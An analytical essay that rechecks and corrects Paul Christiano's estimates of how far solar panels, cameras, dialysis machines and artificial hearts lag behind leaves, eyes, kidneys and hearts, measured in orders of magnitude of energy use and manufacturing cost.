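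Over their lifetimes, solar panels return more energy than many leaves do, relative to the energy used to make them. A panel that recovers that energy in one year and lasts 20 years produces 20 times as much as it took to make. Poorter and colleagues found that leaves recover the energy used to make them in less than half their lifespan, which guarantees only that they return more than twice that energy. A leaf that lived for six months and recovered its energy in 15 to 20 days would return about 9 to 12 times as much as it took to make if it worked equally well throughout. The plant's advantage is that it recovers the energy early and can use it to grow more leaves.

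### Errors in the leaf calculation

Christiano also compared panels and leaves by weight and by the energy needed to make each square metre, but made mistakes in both comparisons. For weight, he took a 40-pound rooftop panel of 60 cells, each 156 millimetres square, and gave its area as about 10 square metres. The cells cover only about 1.5 square metres. He therefore got a weight of 1.8 kilograms per square metre, while Fraunhofer ISE gives 11.6.

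He estimated that rice leaves, at 20 to 50 grams per square metre, were about 50 times lighter than a panel. With the panel's correct weight, they are 230 to 580 times lighter, or 2.4 to 2.8 OOM. The panel collects about ten times as much energy per square metre, so the weight gap for the same output is about 1 OOM smaller. Biologists usually give leaf weight per square metre for dried leaves. Living leaves are several times heavier because of their water, which would narrow the gap further.

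His calculation of manufacturing energy has two more errors, and both make his result too low. He gives ten square metres of leaves a weight of 40 grams, but at 20 to 50 grams per square metre, they would weigh 200 to 500 grams. He also uses the energy content of fresh spinach, about 0.2 kilocalories per gram. Fresh spinach is mostly water, but the weight of the rice leaves is for dry matter, which contains about 4 kilocalories per gram. Ten square metres of leaves therefore contain 0.9 to 2.4 kilowatt-hours, 100 to 250 times as much as the 0.01 he calculated.

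This explains a result that puzzled Christiano. His figures implied that a leaf could capture the energy needed to make it in about a minute of full sun, more than 100 times faster than any plant doubles. He concluded that he did not have much confidence in his estimates of manufacturing costs. Using the energy content of dry matter raises the time to only about 20 minutes. Correcting the weight as well raises it to between 2 and 5 hours of full sun.

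The remaining difference comes from the assumptions about sunlight. The one-minute estimate requires a leaf to store about 5% of the light, which is above the theoretical limit for C3 plants. At the 2.2% that Yin and Struik estimated for well-managed crops, and with the equivalent of five hours of full sun a day, the payback period is between 0.9 and 2.1 days, a range that includes the fastest duckweed's 1.8 days. This removes the mismatch of more than 2 OOM, though the close match is partly luck, because rice leaves are only a stand-in for duckweed and the calculation ignores the sugar that plants burn while building tissue.

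The corrections also reduce the gap in manufacturing energy per square metre, which Christiano put at about 6 OOM. He estimated from their price that ten square metres of panels, which produce about 2,000 watts, take 40,000 kilowatt-hours to manufacture. That is 4.2 to 4.6 OOM more than the corrected figure for leaves. Using the measured 3.6 kilowatt-hours per watt instead reduces the gap to between 3.5 and 3.9 OOM.

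### Falling prices

Christiano estimated that solar panels became practical in the 1960s, when they cost about 100 times as much as when he was writing. Fraunhofer ISE, which has firmer figures for later decades, reports that a medium-sized rooftop system in Germany cost around €14,000 per kilowatt in 1990 and less than 9% of that at the end of 2024. Over 44 years, the price of panels fell by about 25.7% each time the total number ever made doubled. At that rate, a tenfold fall in price takes nearly eight doublings.

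The energy needed to make solar panels has fallen more slowly than their price. Manufacturers cut silicon use from about 16 grams per watt in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024 by slicing it thinner, wasting less and making more efficient cells. But over 24 years, the payback period fell by only 12.8% with each doubling of production, half the rate for prices. The average large solar plant cost €617 per kilowatt in 2023, or about two thirds of a dollar per watt. Christiano's price method would now give a payback period of about 2,700 days instead of 4,000, mainly because solar plants are cheaper.

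A forecaster who used prices would therefore expect panels to catch up with plants much sooner than one who used energy. At the historical rate, manufacturers would need almost 17 more doublings of production to shorten the payback period tenfold. The world had installed about 2.2 terawatts of panels by the end of 2024, and 17 doublings would bring that to more than 250,000 terawatts, over twice the roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight that Blankenship and colleagues estimate reaches the Earth. To close the remaining gap of more than 100-fold, manufacturers would have to find a very different way to make panels.

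### What the leaf and the panel have to pay for

Evolution and engineers seem to optimize for different things here, because sunlight and the energy needed for construction probably don't matter equally to both. Sunlight is often plentiful compared with the other things a plant needs. Carbon dioxide enters a leaf through pores that also let water out. Zhu and colleagues explain that opening the pores wider brings smaller and smaller gains in sugar, while water loss rises in proportion. In a typical C3 leaf, the carbon dioxide concentration at Rubisco is only about half that of the air outside. When researchers raised the carbon dioxide around the Illinois soybeans from 380 to 550 parts per million, the crop converted 19% more of the light it intercepted.

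Nitrogen also limits the efficiency of plants, which need it to make Rubisco and other proteins. Fertilizer greatly increases the efficiency of barley, oats, rice and wheat. Panels need neither water nor nitrogen to produce electricity, so they are more efficient partly because they have fewer resources to conserve.

Competition can also make wasting light worthwhile. A leaf in full sun may have to get rid of up to 80% of the energy it absorbs to avoid damage. Blankenship and colleagues suggest that absorbing so much light may still help a plant by shading its rivals. A field of plants with paler leaves would produce more in total, since more light would reach the lower leaves, but a single pale plant in a wild meadow would lose light to its neighbours. This waste reflects a difference in goals, not poor design. Evolution has also left some real inefficiencies. Yin and Struik estimate that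 C3 crops would gain roughly a tenth or more in daily photosynthesis if they distributed nitrogen among their leaves in proportion to the light each leaf receives.

Grazing and wear favour leaves that quickly recover the energy used to build them. A leaf that does so in 20 days has made a net gain even if a caterpillar eats it after 30. Leaves also contain protective compounds called soluble phenolics, which take 2 to 3 grams of sugar per gram to make. Bright light damages a protein at the centre of the photosynthetic machinery, so leaves constantly replace it. Solar panels sit behind glass for decades without repairing themselves, but they must recover the energy used to make the glass as well as the rest of the panel.

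Solar companies face nearly the opposite prices. Panels sold for about $0.13 per watt in 2024, about a fifth of the cost of a large solar plant. Most of the rest goes on things such as land, labour, mounting frames and the grid connection, and many of these costs depend on the area covered. If all of the other $0.54 per watt depended on area, raising efficiency from 20% to 25% would save about $0.11 per watt, almost as much as the panel costs. The real saving is smaller because the cost of a grid connection depends on power rather than area, but it is still a strong reason to make panels efficient.

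A duckweed competes for the surface of a pond largely by doubling faster than its neighbours. Companies have much less reason to shorten the energy payback period of solar panels. At the $0.03 per kilowatt-hour that Christiano gives for energy at its source, the 3.6 kilowatt-hours needed per watt cost about $0.11, a sixth of the price per watt of a solar plant. The industry has also grown despite slow payback. Installed capacity grew by about 27% a year between 2014 and 2024, and with a payback period of one year, building the new panels took the equivalent of only about a quarter of the existing panels' output.

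Leaves and panels therefore each do better on the measure that matters more for them, as in the cable example. Averaging the two gaps partly corrects for this. Panels are about 1 OOM better at using sunlight and 2.3 OOM worse on the energy needed to build them, so they are about 0.7 OOM worse on average, a factor of four or five. This is only a rough guide, since it assumes that a designer could trade sunlight for building energy as evenly as copper for electricity. It also leaves out the leaf's water and nitrogen and the panel's land and labour.

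## Eyes and cameras

Christiano's figures for eyes and cameras rest mostly on one study of image sensors, the chips that turn light into electrical signals. Skorka and Joseph (2011), in *Toward a digital camera to rival the human eye*, compared 24 sensors with the human eye on measures including power, spatial resolution (how fine a detail the sensor can detect), temporal resolution (how quick a change it can detect), dark limit (the dimmest light in which it works) and dynamic range (the ratio of the brightest to the dimmest light it can handle). They assumed that each sensor had a perfect lens, so their results describe chips more than whole cameras.

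The sensors trailed the eye by 1.6 to 4.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 40 to about 30,000. Dynamic range and the dark limit held them back most. Skorka and Joseph thought the way chips were made might be the cause. The retina has several layers, but most sensors of the time were flat, so their circuits took up area that could have collected light. Skorka and Joseph recommended stacking the circuits underneath, as phone cameras now commonly do.

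### Combining the measures

Christiano wanted a single number for how each camera compares with the eye. He considered a 2003 sensor from the chip maker Atmel the most balanced of the group. It used about ten times as much power as the eye, with a tenth of the temporal resolution and a hundredth of the precision. He judged that most of these properties trade off linearly against power, so a camera could run ten times as fast on ten times the power. On that assumption the three shortfalls multiply, making the Atmel about 10,000 times worse than the eye, or 4 OOM. Christiano gives 4 to 5 OOM for the Atmel and about 6 for most of the others.

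He thought this was too generous to the eye, because the eye does not reach its best figures all at the same time. The study reports its resolution at the centre of the visual field, but most of the field is much less sharp. The dark limit is the brightness below which people stop recognizing colours, but the eye has probably lost some detail and speed before the light gets that dim. Tests of temporal resolution use coarse flickering patterns. If neighbouring receptors respond at slightly different moments, the eye would see less detail in anything that changes that fast.

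The error from sharpness alone can be large. The photography tutorial Cambridge in Colour's *Cameras vs. the Human Eye* says that a person with 20/20 vision can resolve as much detail as a 52-megapixel camera with a 60° angle of view. This assumes a square picture with 120 pixels per degree, since (60 × 120)² is about 52 million. The tutorial calls such calculations misleading because only central vision is 20/20. Sharpness falls to roughly half at 2° from the centre and to a sixth at 10°. If the eye resolves 120/(1 + e/2) pixels per degree at an angle of e degrees from the centre, the whole field out to 30° contains only about 0.7 million pixels, 1.9 OOM fewer than 52 million. People rarely notice the blur away from the centre because they move their eyes several times a second, pointing the sharp centre at whatever interests them.

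Christiano lowered the Atmel's gap to 3 or 4 OOM, and his best guess for cameras in general was about 3. The sharpness calculation suggests that he could have deducted more. But he also assumed a linear trade-off, which may have made the cameras look better than they are. Random variation in the number of photons that arrive makes a picture noisy. The ratio of signal to noise grows only with the square root of the number of photons counted, so a picture ten times cleaner needs 100 times as many. On any measure that depends on noise, a tenfold shortfall should therefore count as 2 OOM. These two errors work in opposite directions, and each could be larger than 1 OOM, so his estimate of 3 OOM could easily be too high or too low by 1 or 2 OOM.

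### Newer sensors

The sensors in the study are now more than 15 years old. The largest phone sensors have 200 million pixels, which they combine in groups of 16 in dim light to produce 12.5-megapixel pictures. Phones can also film faster than the eye can follow, so they don't share the Atmel's shortfall in temporal resolution. In good light, the main remaining difference between the eye and a phone camera is power use.

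We can estimate the retina's power use from the brain's, which is about 14 milliwatts per gram (20 watts over 1.4 kilograms). A human retina weighs about a third of a gram, so at the same rate it would use about 5 milliwatts. The true figure could be twice that, since light receptors use a lot of energy for their weight.

A phone sensor filming 12 million pixels 60 times a second uses very roughly 300 milliwatts, or 0.4 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) each time it reads a pixel. The eye's energy use per pixel depends on what counts as a pixel. Christiano uses 100 million, which is close to the number of receptors. Most of these are rods, which work in dim light and pool their signals in large groups. By the calculation above, the eye can resolve only 0.7 million points. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, which suggests the smaller number is closer to the amount of detail sent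 to the brain.

| Pixels in the eye | Eye's energy per reading (nanojoules) | Phone sensor's gap (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million receptors | 0.0008 | 2.7 worse |
| 0.7 million resolvable points | 0.12 | 0.5 worse |

Both rows use an assumed rate of 60 readings a second for the eye. In daylight, the phone sensor therefore trails the eye by 0.5 to 2.7 orders of magnitude, and most of that range comes from a choice about how to count.

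The eye's advantage is clearer in the dark. A single photon can trigger a rod. An ordinary sensor makes an error of an electron or two whenever it reads a pixel, which is enough to hide the one electron that a photon releases. Single-photon detectors avoid this problem by setting off an avalanche of electrons for each photon, so the circuit only has to count pulses. Canon sells a camera with 3.2 million such pixels. But heat can also set off an avalanche. At room temperature, a good detector gives a false count every second or so, while a monkey's rod gives one every two or three minutes. The rod's rate is about 2 OOM lower per detector, although the camera's pixels are several times wider than a rod.

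The nerve cells that carry signals out of the retina respond mainly to change, and event cameras also copy this feature of the eye. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal only when the brightness it detects changes, so the camera sends almost nothing while the scene is still. Event cameras with about a million pixels draw tens of milliwatts and time each change to within a fraction of a millisecond. They use perhaps ten times as much power as the retina for a similar number of outputs, but are much faster. They don't record an ordinary picture, which is one reason phones don't rely on them.

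Dynamic range has improved as well. Light Stalking's *Photography*, an undated page on a hobby site, puts the dynamic range of most modern professional sensors at 10 to almost 15 stops. Each stop is a doubling of brightness, so 15 stops is a factor of about 33,000, or 4.5 OOM. The eye works over a much wider range, from starlight to full sun, but may take half an hour to adjust to the dark. The gap between eye and camera therefore depends on whether the eye has time to adapt.

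### The price of a camera

Christiano also compared the energy needed to make a camera and an eye. He priced a phone camera at $15 and converted this to 600 kilowatt-hours, but his usual rate gives 300. He estimated that an eye contains about 5 kilocalories of tissue, or 0.006 kilowatt-hours. Using the corrected 300, the camera takes 50,000 times as much energy, or 4.7 OOM more. He added another OOM because the camera had 10 million pixels and he counted 100 million for the eye. The corrected total is 5.7 OOM, close to the 6 he reported.

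If the eye has only 0.7 million useful pixels, the camera has 14 times as many, and the gap falls to about 3.5 OOM. Converting the price to energy may account for up to 1 OOM of that gap, as it does for other products.

The price of digital cameras has fallen much faster than their performance has improved. Christiano estimates that a one-megapixel camera cost $10,000 in 1991, and that a ten-megapixel one cost $15 when he was writing. The price per pixel fell by a factor of almost 7,000, or 3.8 OOM, in a little under 30 years. This comparison exaggerates the fall, because the 1991 price was for a complete camera, while the $15 camera relies on the phone for its battery, screen and processor. He thought raw performance had improved by only 1 to 2 OOM since the early 1990s. None of the study's sensors from 2003 to 2008 clearly beat the Atmel. Prices therefore exaggerate how fast engineers are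 catching up with evolution, as they do for solar panels.

### What vision costs an animal

Comparing the power use of eyes and cameras is fair only if natural selection strongly favored eyes that use less energy. Mexican tetras provide unusually good evidence, because some live in rivers and have normal eyes, while others live in caves and are blind. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated the energy used by the eyes and the part of the brain that receives their signals. Vision took 15% of the resting energy of a sighted fish weighing 1 gram, and 5% in a fish of 8.5 grams, whose eyes and brain were smaller relative to its body. A mutation that cut the energy used for vision by 10% would save the small fish 1.5% of its resting energy.

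The same saving would hardly matter to a person. Two retinas at 5 milliwatts each use about one part in 8,000 of the body's 80 watts, so making them 10% more efficient would save one part in 80,000. If human retinas use little power, humans may have inherited this trait from much smaller ancestors, for whom it mattered more. Processing images in the brain uses far more power, but a comparison with an image sensor doesn't include that.

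Cave animals often lose their eyes, which looks like further evidence that eyes are expensive. But there are other explanations. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, a review of this long debate, describes three:

- **Energy.** Animals without eyes need less food. Cavefish embryos still begin to form eyes, which later degenerate, so the saving probably comes from not maintaining them in adults.
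- **Side effects.** A gene that helps in the dark may also damage the eyes. Raising the activity of one such gene, *sonic hedgehog*, gives the fish more taste buds and causes their eyes to degenerate.
- **Chance.** Mutations that damage the eyes do no harm in the dark, so selection no longer removes them, and some spread through the population by luck.

The chance explanation needs enough time to work. The review gives a formula for the probability that a broken version of a gene has replaced the working one throughout a population:

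P = 1 − (4Nυ + 1)e^(−υt)

Here N is the population size, υ is the rate of such mutations per gene per generation, and t is the number of generations. With about 200 fish and a rate of 1 in 100,000, the 4Nυ term is tiny, so P depends almost entirely on υt. The review gives a probability of 0.63 for a population separated for 50,000 years, with five years per generation. But that is only 10,000 generations, for which P is about 0.09. P reaches 0.63 after 100,000 generations, which would fit into 50,000 years if the fish bred every six months, as they do in the laboratory. The most thorough estimate of the separation, 161,000 to 191,000 generations, gives 0.80 to 0.85. Chance alone could therefore have removed the eyes, so their loss is only weak evidence that energy mattered. The measurements by Moran and colleagues are much better evidence.

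*Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes a case that seems to count against the energy explanation. Some South American fish navigate by producing electric fields, which can use up to a quarter of their energy. A cave population has lost its eyes but produces stronger fields, on average, than its relatives nearby on the surface. The study concludes that food must be available in the cave and that the eyes probably disappeared by chance. However, because an electric sense is useful in the dark and eyes are not, selection could have removed the eyes to save energy while keeping the electric sense, even though it uses more.

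Animals can also devote fewer resources to vision within one lifetime. The deer ked, a biting fly, breaks off its wings when it finds a deer and spends the rest of its life in the fur. *Visual adaptation of a biting fly that permanently foregoes flight* (Santer, Wilcockson and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the ked's genes for light-sensing proteins were about half as active in wingless flies as in flying ones. The researchers caught the flying keds in August and took the wingless ones from deer in March, so age or season may explain part of the difference.

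*Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design* (Heras and Laughlin, 2026) models how an eye's resources are divided between the optics, which form the image, and the receptors, which detect it. The model uses volume to represent the space an eye takes up, the materials in it and the effort of carrying it. It adds an amount for the receptors' high energy use, expressed as the weight of ordinary tissue that would use as much energy. This weight is a receptor's energy use divided by the animal's energy use per gram of body weight.

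This method resembles Christiano's conversion of prices into energy, but the exchange rate comes from the animal's budget. The rate is uncertain, and Heras and Laughlin tried a range of values. In their models of camera-type eyes, the best designs devoted 30% to 60% of the total to receptors. In real day-flying insects, which have compound eyes, receptors also take up a large share of each eye's volume. If optics take a similar share of a camera's cost, then assuming a perfect lens, as Skorka and Joseph did, leaves out 40% to 70% of the cost, an error of at most about 0.5 OOM.

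The models also show that, among evolved eyes, a camera-type eye gathers 10 to 100 times as much information as a compound eye that uses the same total resources. A camera that trailed the human eye by two orders of magnitude might therefore match a fly's eye. The models cover only daylight and use insect-type receptors, so the ratio for a human eye could be different.

Camera makers face somewhat different constraints. An hour of filming at 300 milliwatts uses about 2% of a phone's battery, a smaller share than a small fish uses for vision but enough for designers to notice. They also care about price and the thickness of the phone. Evolution had to solve a supply problem as well, because a retina depends on oxygen from the blood, while a wire can deliver as much power as a camera sensor needs. In the line of fish that evolved a special organ for delivering more oxygen to the eye, the retina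 became 30% thicker, according to *Retinal oxygen supply shaped the functional evolution of the vertebrate eye*. Lines that later lost the organ mostly went back to thinner retinas.

### Seeing and taking pictures

Cameras and eyes also do different jobs. Luminous Landscape's *The camera versus the human eye*, a photography essay, points out that a camera records a whole scene in an instant, and that its designers try to reproduce colours as a person would see them. A viewer may look at any part of the picture, so all of it has to be sharp. Few people would buy a camera that was sharp only in the middle, even though it would use far fewer pixels. An animal needs only enough information to decide what to do next, and it can look again.

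A computer simulation shows how strongly an eye's task affects its design. In *What if Eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) evolved simulated animals that each began with a single eye containing one light receptor. Mutations could add or remove receptors and eyes, or move the eyes around the body. Each animal then learned its task by trial and error, and the next generation descended from the most successful designs.

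One group had to move through a maze as fast as possible without hitting the walls. After 50 generations, most of them had seven eyes spread around the body, with four receptors each. Another group had to tell food from two similar-looking poisonous objects. These animals evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each. The published version of *What if eye...?* reports five runs for each task, with different random starting points.

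In a further experiment on the food task, the researchers first let only the size of the pupil evolve. The pupil shrank almost to a pinhole, which made the image sharper but let in little light. After 30 generations, they also let a piece of light-bending material mutate. Performance dropped at first, but the material gradually became a focusing lens and the pupil grew wide again. Animals without lenses had found food only by luck, while the best animals with lenses found it consistently.

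In the January 2025 preprint, Tiwary and colleagues scored the simulated animals on their movement, their collisions and whether they reached food or poison. They deducted nothing for the resources needed to build or run an eye, and the main limit on the number of receptors was space. The difference between the two groups therefore came from the task alone. Real animals, by contrast, have several tasks at once and must also use resources to build and run their eyes.

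The maze animals' eyes have fewer receptors, 28 against 450 (a gap of 1.2 OOM), but they are better for getting through a maze, where a wide view matters more than detail. Part of the gap between eyes and phone cameras could likewise reflect the different tasks they are suited to. A closer counterpart to an animal's eye would be a camera that steers a robot or a drone, which also has to act on what it detects and carry its own power supply. The researchers hope their method will help engineers design such cameras, according to MIT's *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems*.

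## Hearts, kidneys and the machines that replace them

A machine that replaces a kidney or a heart has to keep a patient alive, as the organ did, whereas cameras and eyes do different jobs. In Christiano's table, dialysis machines are 3 orders of magnitude (OOM) behind kidneys on energy, and artificial hearts are 1 to 2 OOM behind hearts. Measured figures also give a gap of up to 3 OOM for kidneys, though for different reasons, but less than half an OOM for the newest artificial hearts.

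### What a kidney uses

A dialysis machine passes the patient's blood along one side of a thin membrane and a clean salt solution, called dialysate, along the other. Waste molecules drift through the membrane into the dialysate, which then goes down the drain. Christiano estimated that the machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or about 170 watts averaged over the week. He did not know how much power kidneys use, but he guessed 0.5 watts because they make up about 0.5% of the body's mass, and 0.5% of the body's 80 watts is 0.4 watts. By these estimates, the machine uses 340 times as much power as the kidneys, or about 2.5 orders of magnitude more.

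Christiano's guess assumes that every kilogram of the body uses the same amount of power. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2010), in *Specific metabolic rates of major organs and tissues across adulthood*, tested published metabolic rates for individual organs. They measured the organs of 131 adults with magnetic resonance imaging, multiplied each organ's mass by its rate, and compared the total with the energy each person used at rest. On average the two agreed to within 1%. The rate for kidneys is 440 kilocalories per kilogram per day, about 100 times the rate for fat tissue. An average pair weighed 0.29 kilograms and so used about 6.2 watts, 12 times the guess. The measurements fit a slightly lower figure better, between 4.7 and 6.0 watts, which hardly changes the gap.

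Kidneys need so much energy because they filter about 180 litres of fluid out of the blood every day and then take back nearly all of the water, salt and sugar in it. Using 6.2 watts instead of 0.5 reduces the gap from 2.5 orders of magnitude to 1.4.

### What a dialysis machine uses

Christiano's figure for the machine holds up better. Barraclough, Moller and colleagues (2024), in *Updating the Data*, metered two Australian clinics for two weeks each. The dialysis machines used 2.2 kilowatt-hours per treatment in one clinic and 3.1 in the other. The water purification plants used more than the machines and brought the totals to 5.3 and 10.3 kilowatt-hours. At the usual three treatments a week, that averages 95 to 184 watts.

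Much of the energy a dialysis machine itself uses goes to heating water, which kidneys don't need to do because the blood they filter is already warm. A four-hour session uses at least 120 litres of dialysate, and warming 120 litres from 20°C to body temperature takes about 2.4 kilowatt-hours, roughly what each machine used in total.

The comparison should also include power-station losses and the energy used to make disposable parts. The kidneys run on food, so the machine's electricity should be counted as the fuel burned to generate it, which at 40% efficiency contains 2.5 times as much energy. *Allo-Hemodialysis*, a 2026 review, reports that each session also leaves about a kilogram of plastic waste. Christiano puts the energy needed to make plastics such as PVC at about 20 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so making the discarded tubing and filters may take about as much energy as the machine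 uses in electricity.

| What is counted | Machine (watts) | Kidneys (watts) | Machine's gap (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's estimates | 170 | 0.5 | 2.5 worse |
| Christiano's machine, measured kidneys | 170 | 6.2 | 1.4 worse |
| Measured electricity | 95–184 | 6.2 | 1.2–1.5 worse |
| Fuel for that electricity | 240–460 | 6.2 | 1.6–1.9 worse |
| Fuel and disposable plastic | 590–820 | 6.2 | 2.0–2.1 worse |

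### The work that dialysis leaves undone

The machine does much less cleaning than the kidneys, which the table doesn't account for. Doctors aim for each session to clear urea, the main waste product from protein, from about 50 litres of body fluid, so three sessions a week clean about 150 litres. Healthy kidneys filter about 1,260 litres a week. Per litre cleaned, the machine is worse by a further factor of 8, or 0.9 OOM, which brings the total gap to about 3 OOM. The factor is smaller for urea, because kidneys let some of it back into the blood.

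Whether to add this 0.9 depends on how one defines the job. People can live normally with one kidney, so two provide more capacity than survival requires. The gap is about 2 OOM if the job is to keep someone alive and about 3 if it is to clean blood. Christiano's table is right under the second definition because his errors roughly cancel. He set the kidneys' power too low, but he also left out the fuel, the plastic and the difference in the work done.

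Kidneys also do jobs that a dialysis machine does not. They make erythropoietin, which prompts the bone marrow to produce red blood cells, renin, which helps control blood pressure, and calcitriol, which regulates calcium. *Residual Kidney Function in Hemodialysis* describes drugs that replace erythropoietin and calcitriol, but patients respond to them unevenly, and the erythropoietin substitutes can raise the risk of clots and stroke. Kidneys also selectively reabsorb substances from the fluid they filter, while a dialysis membrane sorts molecules mainly by size. *Immune Dysfunction in Uremia* notes that a transplant reverses some of the damage from kidney failure that dialysis cannot. No one has a good way to express these differences in watts, so comparing energy use alone understates how far the machine is behind.

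### A machine that plugs into the wall

Kidneys account for about 8% of the energy a resting person uses, so natural selection should favor economical ones. Clinics have very little incentive to save energy in their dialysis machines. The Centre for Sustainable Healthcare's *retro fit heat exchangers haemodialysis machines case study* describes a £189 part that uses warm waste dialysate to heat the incoming water. It saves 0.86 kilowatt-hours per treatment, which was worth about 8 pence. A British hospital group that fitted the part to 52 machines expected to save about £2,500 a year.

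In one of the Australian clinics, the water plant ran in the wrong mode for ten days and used 8.7 kilowatt-hours per treatment instead of 7.2. Clinics could not easily compare the energy and water use of equipment before buying it, so Barraclough and colleagues wanted manufacturers to have to publish these figures, as makers of refrigerators do. Designers gain little by reducing energy use that buyers can't see. Some of the gap of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude therefore comes from a lack of interest in saving energy.

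Christiano's comparison of manufacturing costs also needs correcting. He divided the $15,000 price of a machine among 15 patients, which would require it to run about 150 of the 168 hours in a week. The two Australian clinics gave 143 treatments a week in 15 chairs and 103 in 12, so each chair served about three patients. At $5,000 per patient, the price converts to 100,000 kilowatt-hours. The tissue in a pair of kidneys contains about 0.5 kilowatt-hours, at Christiano's figure of 1.5 kilocalories per gram. The gap is 5.3 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the 5 he calculated before lowering it to 4 to allow for patents, licences and an inefficient industry.

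### The heart's power

The heart uses energy at the same rate per kilogram as the kidneys. At an average of 0.31 kilograms, it consumes about 6.6 watts at rest, compared with Christiano's figure of 2.5 watts. Its pumping power is pressure times flow. In 20 healthy adults, the left side of the heart delivered 1.40 watts, according to *NT‐proBNP is a weak indicator of cardiac function and haemodynamic response*. The right side, which pumps blood through the lungs at much lower pressure, adds perhaps 0.2 watts. The heart therefore converts about a quarter of the energy it uses into pumping power, near the top of the normal range of 10% to 25% given in *Science of left ventricular unloading*.

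Engineers have built two kinds of replacement. An assist pump leaves the heart in place and helps its left side, while a total artificial heart replaces both sides. The most widely used long-term assist pump, the HeartMate 3, draws 3 to 7 watts, as *Impact of an Accessory for Left Ventricular Assist Devices on Device Flow* reports. BiVACOR, a total artificial heart now in trials, has a single spinning rotor that magnets hold in place without contact. Bagley (2026) reports in *With "Real Momentum," Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter* that it needs about 1 watt for each litre it pumps per minute. The article's main source is a surgeon who is also BiVACOR's chief medical officer.

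The healthy adults' hearts pumped 5.9 litres a minute at rest. BiVACOR would need about 5.9 watts to pump that much, slightly less than a heart uses. If we count the fuel burned at the power station, it would need about 15 watts, or 0.35 OOM more than the heart. Christiano based his range of 1 to 2 OOM on an upper bound, having read that an artificial heart draws much less than 50 watts, so the range was likely to be too wide.

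*One Thousand Dollar Assist Heart Pump for Patients from Developing Countries*, from 2007, had already described a cheaper pump that came close to matching the heart in operation. It weighed 150 grams and turned 24.7% of its electricity into pumping. In manufacturing, though, the pump is 4.6 orders of magnitude worse, because even its $1,000 price converts to 20,000 kilowatt-hours, while a heart's tissue contains only about 0.5 kilowatt-hours. The conversion from price to energy might explain up to 1 of those orders of magnitude.

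### Size, wear and clotting

Christiano compared a 6-kilogram pump with a 0.3-kilogram heart. His figure for the pump matches the weight of the portable driver for the SynCardia, the only total artificial heart approved in the United States. The driver stays outside the body and powers the SynCardia with compressed air. Newer pumps are much smaller. *China's smallest homegrown artificial heart saves end-stage heart failure patient* (Yangcheng Evening News, July 2026) describes a patient in a Chinese trial who received a 75-gram assist pump, a quarter of the weight of a heart. Patients still have to carry a controller and batteries, and one set of batteries for the HeartMate 3 lasts 10 to 17 hours.

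Designers have struggled more with wear than with power. A heart that beats 70 times a minute for 80 years beats almost 3 billion times, and it repairs itself as it goes. Machines that copied the beat with flexing membranes and valves wore out, so designers moved to spinning rotors. Bagley reports that some patients have lived for ten or twenty years on one rotary assist pump. The longest anyone has lived on a SynCardia total artificial heart is just over eight years, according to its maker, Picard Medical (2026). The best machines therefore last about a tenth to a quarter of a human lifetime, a gap of 0.6 to 1 OOM. Most patients have used artificial hearts for only months.

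The BiVACOR trials are still short. Surgeons implanted the device in five American patients between July and November 2024, and all five later received donor hearts, according to the manufacturer. The first patient had the device for eight days. The US regulator allowed implants in another 15 patients, but none had taken place as of March 2026. An Australian patient lived with the device for more than 100 days before a transplant. Two later patients in Australia died of bleeding in the skull several weeks after their operations. An independent review attributed these deaths to the management of blood pressure and blood-thinning drugs rather than to the pump.

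Bleeding and clotting are common problems with these machines. Fuchs and Kadio (2026) explain in *Why Total Artificial Hearts Fail* how a pump can cause both. Flowing blood rubs against the walls of large arteries with a force of 14 to 36 dynes per square centimetre, but in assist pumps with a centrifugal rotor the force is 500 to 3,200. Forces this strong unfold a protein that blood needs for clotting, and an enzyme then cuts up the protein, so patients bleed easily. The metal and plastic surfaces also make blood clot, so patients take blood thinners, which increase the bleeding. At a French hospital, 8 of 20 people with total artificial hearts had strokes and 10 had significant bleeding.

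Better designs reduce the problem. Clots formed in 1.4% of HeartMate 3 pumps in a two-year trial, compared with 13.2% of the previous model, according to *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications*. Aeson, a French artificial heart lined with cow tissue, caused no loss of the clotting protein in its first ten recipients. But a machine that matches the heart on power still treats the blood far worse than the heart does. A comparison of watts leaves out this difference, even though these failures decide how long a patient lives.

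### Why hearts are closer than kidneys

Energy use limits an implanted pump in much the same way as it limits an animal. Each extra watt requires a bigger battery or more frequent charging, and releases heat inside the chest. Patients currently depend on a cable through the skin, which lets in bacteria. At the French hospital, 21% of people with assist pumps developed infections around the cable. Engineers would like to send power through the skin without wires, but they must avoid burning the patient, as the Texas Heart Institute's *KHOU’s Shern-Min Chow Talks Revolutionary BiVACOR Heart with First Patient* explains. This is much easier for a pump that needs 6 watts than for one that needs 60.

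Heart implants come closer to facing the same trade-offs on energy use as their biological counterparts than almost any other engineered system in Christiano's sample, and their energy gap is less than half an order of magnitude (OOM). Dialysis machines run on cheap, unlimited wall power, and their gap is 2 to 3 OOM. The difference in energy supply probably explains some of the difference between the two gaps, but not all of it, because pumping is a simple mechanical job that engineers have practised for centuries, while a kidney has to separate dozens of substances from one another.

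### Machines that nobody builds

Christiano noted that nobody invests in a replacement 100 times less efficient than the organ, and the heart shows why. A heart pump that inefficient would draw 660 watts, eight times the power the whole body uses. It would drain the HeartMate 3's batteries in about five minutes, and no patient could survive the heat.

This distorts the sample. Suppose the best replacements engineers could make today for six organs were worse than the originals by 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 OOM, an average of 2.5. If companies built only the devices that were less than 2 OOM worse, a researcher would find two machines, with gaps of 0 and 1 and an average of 0.5. The gaps would also appear to span 1 OOM instead of 5. A filter like this would make the gaps look small and consistent, as Christiano found them, even if the true gaps were large and varied.

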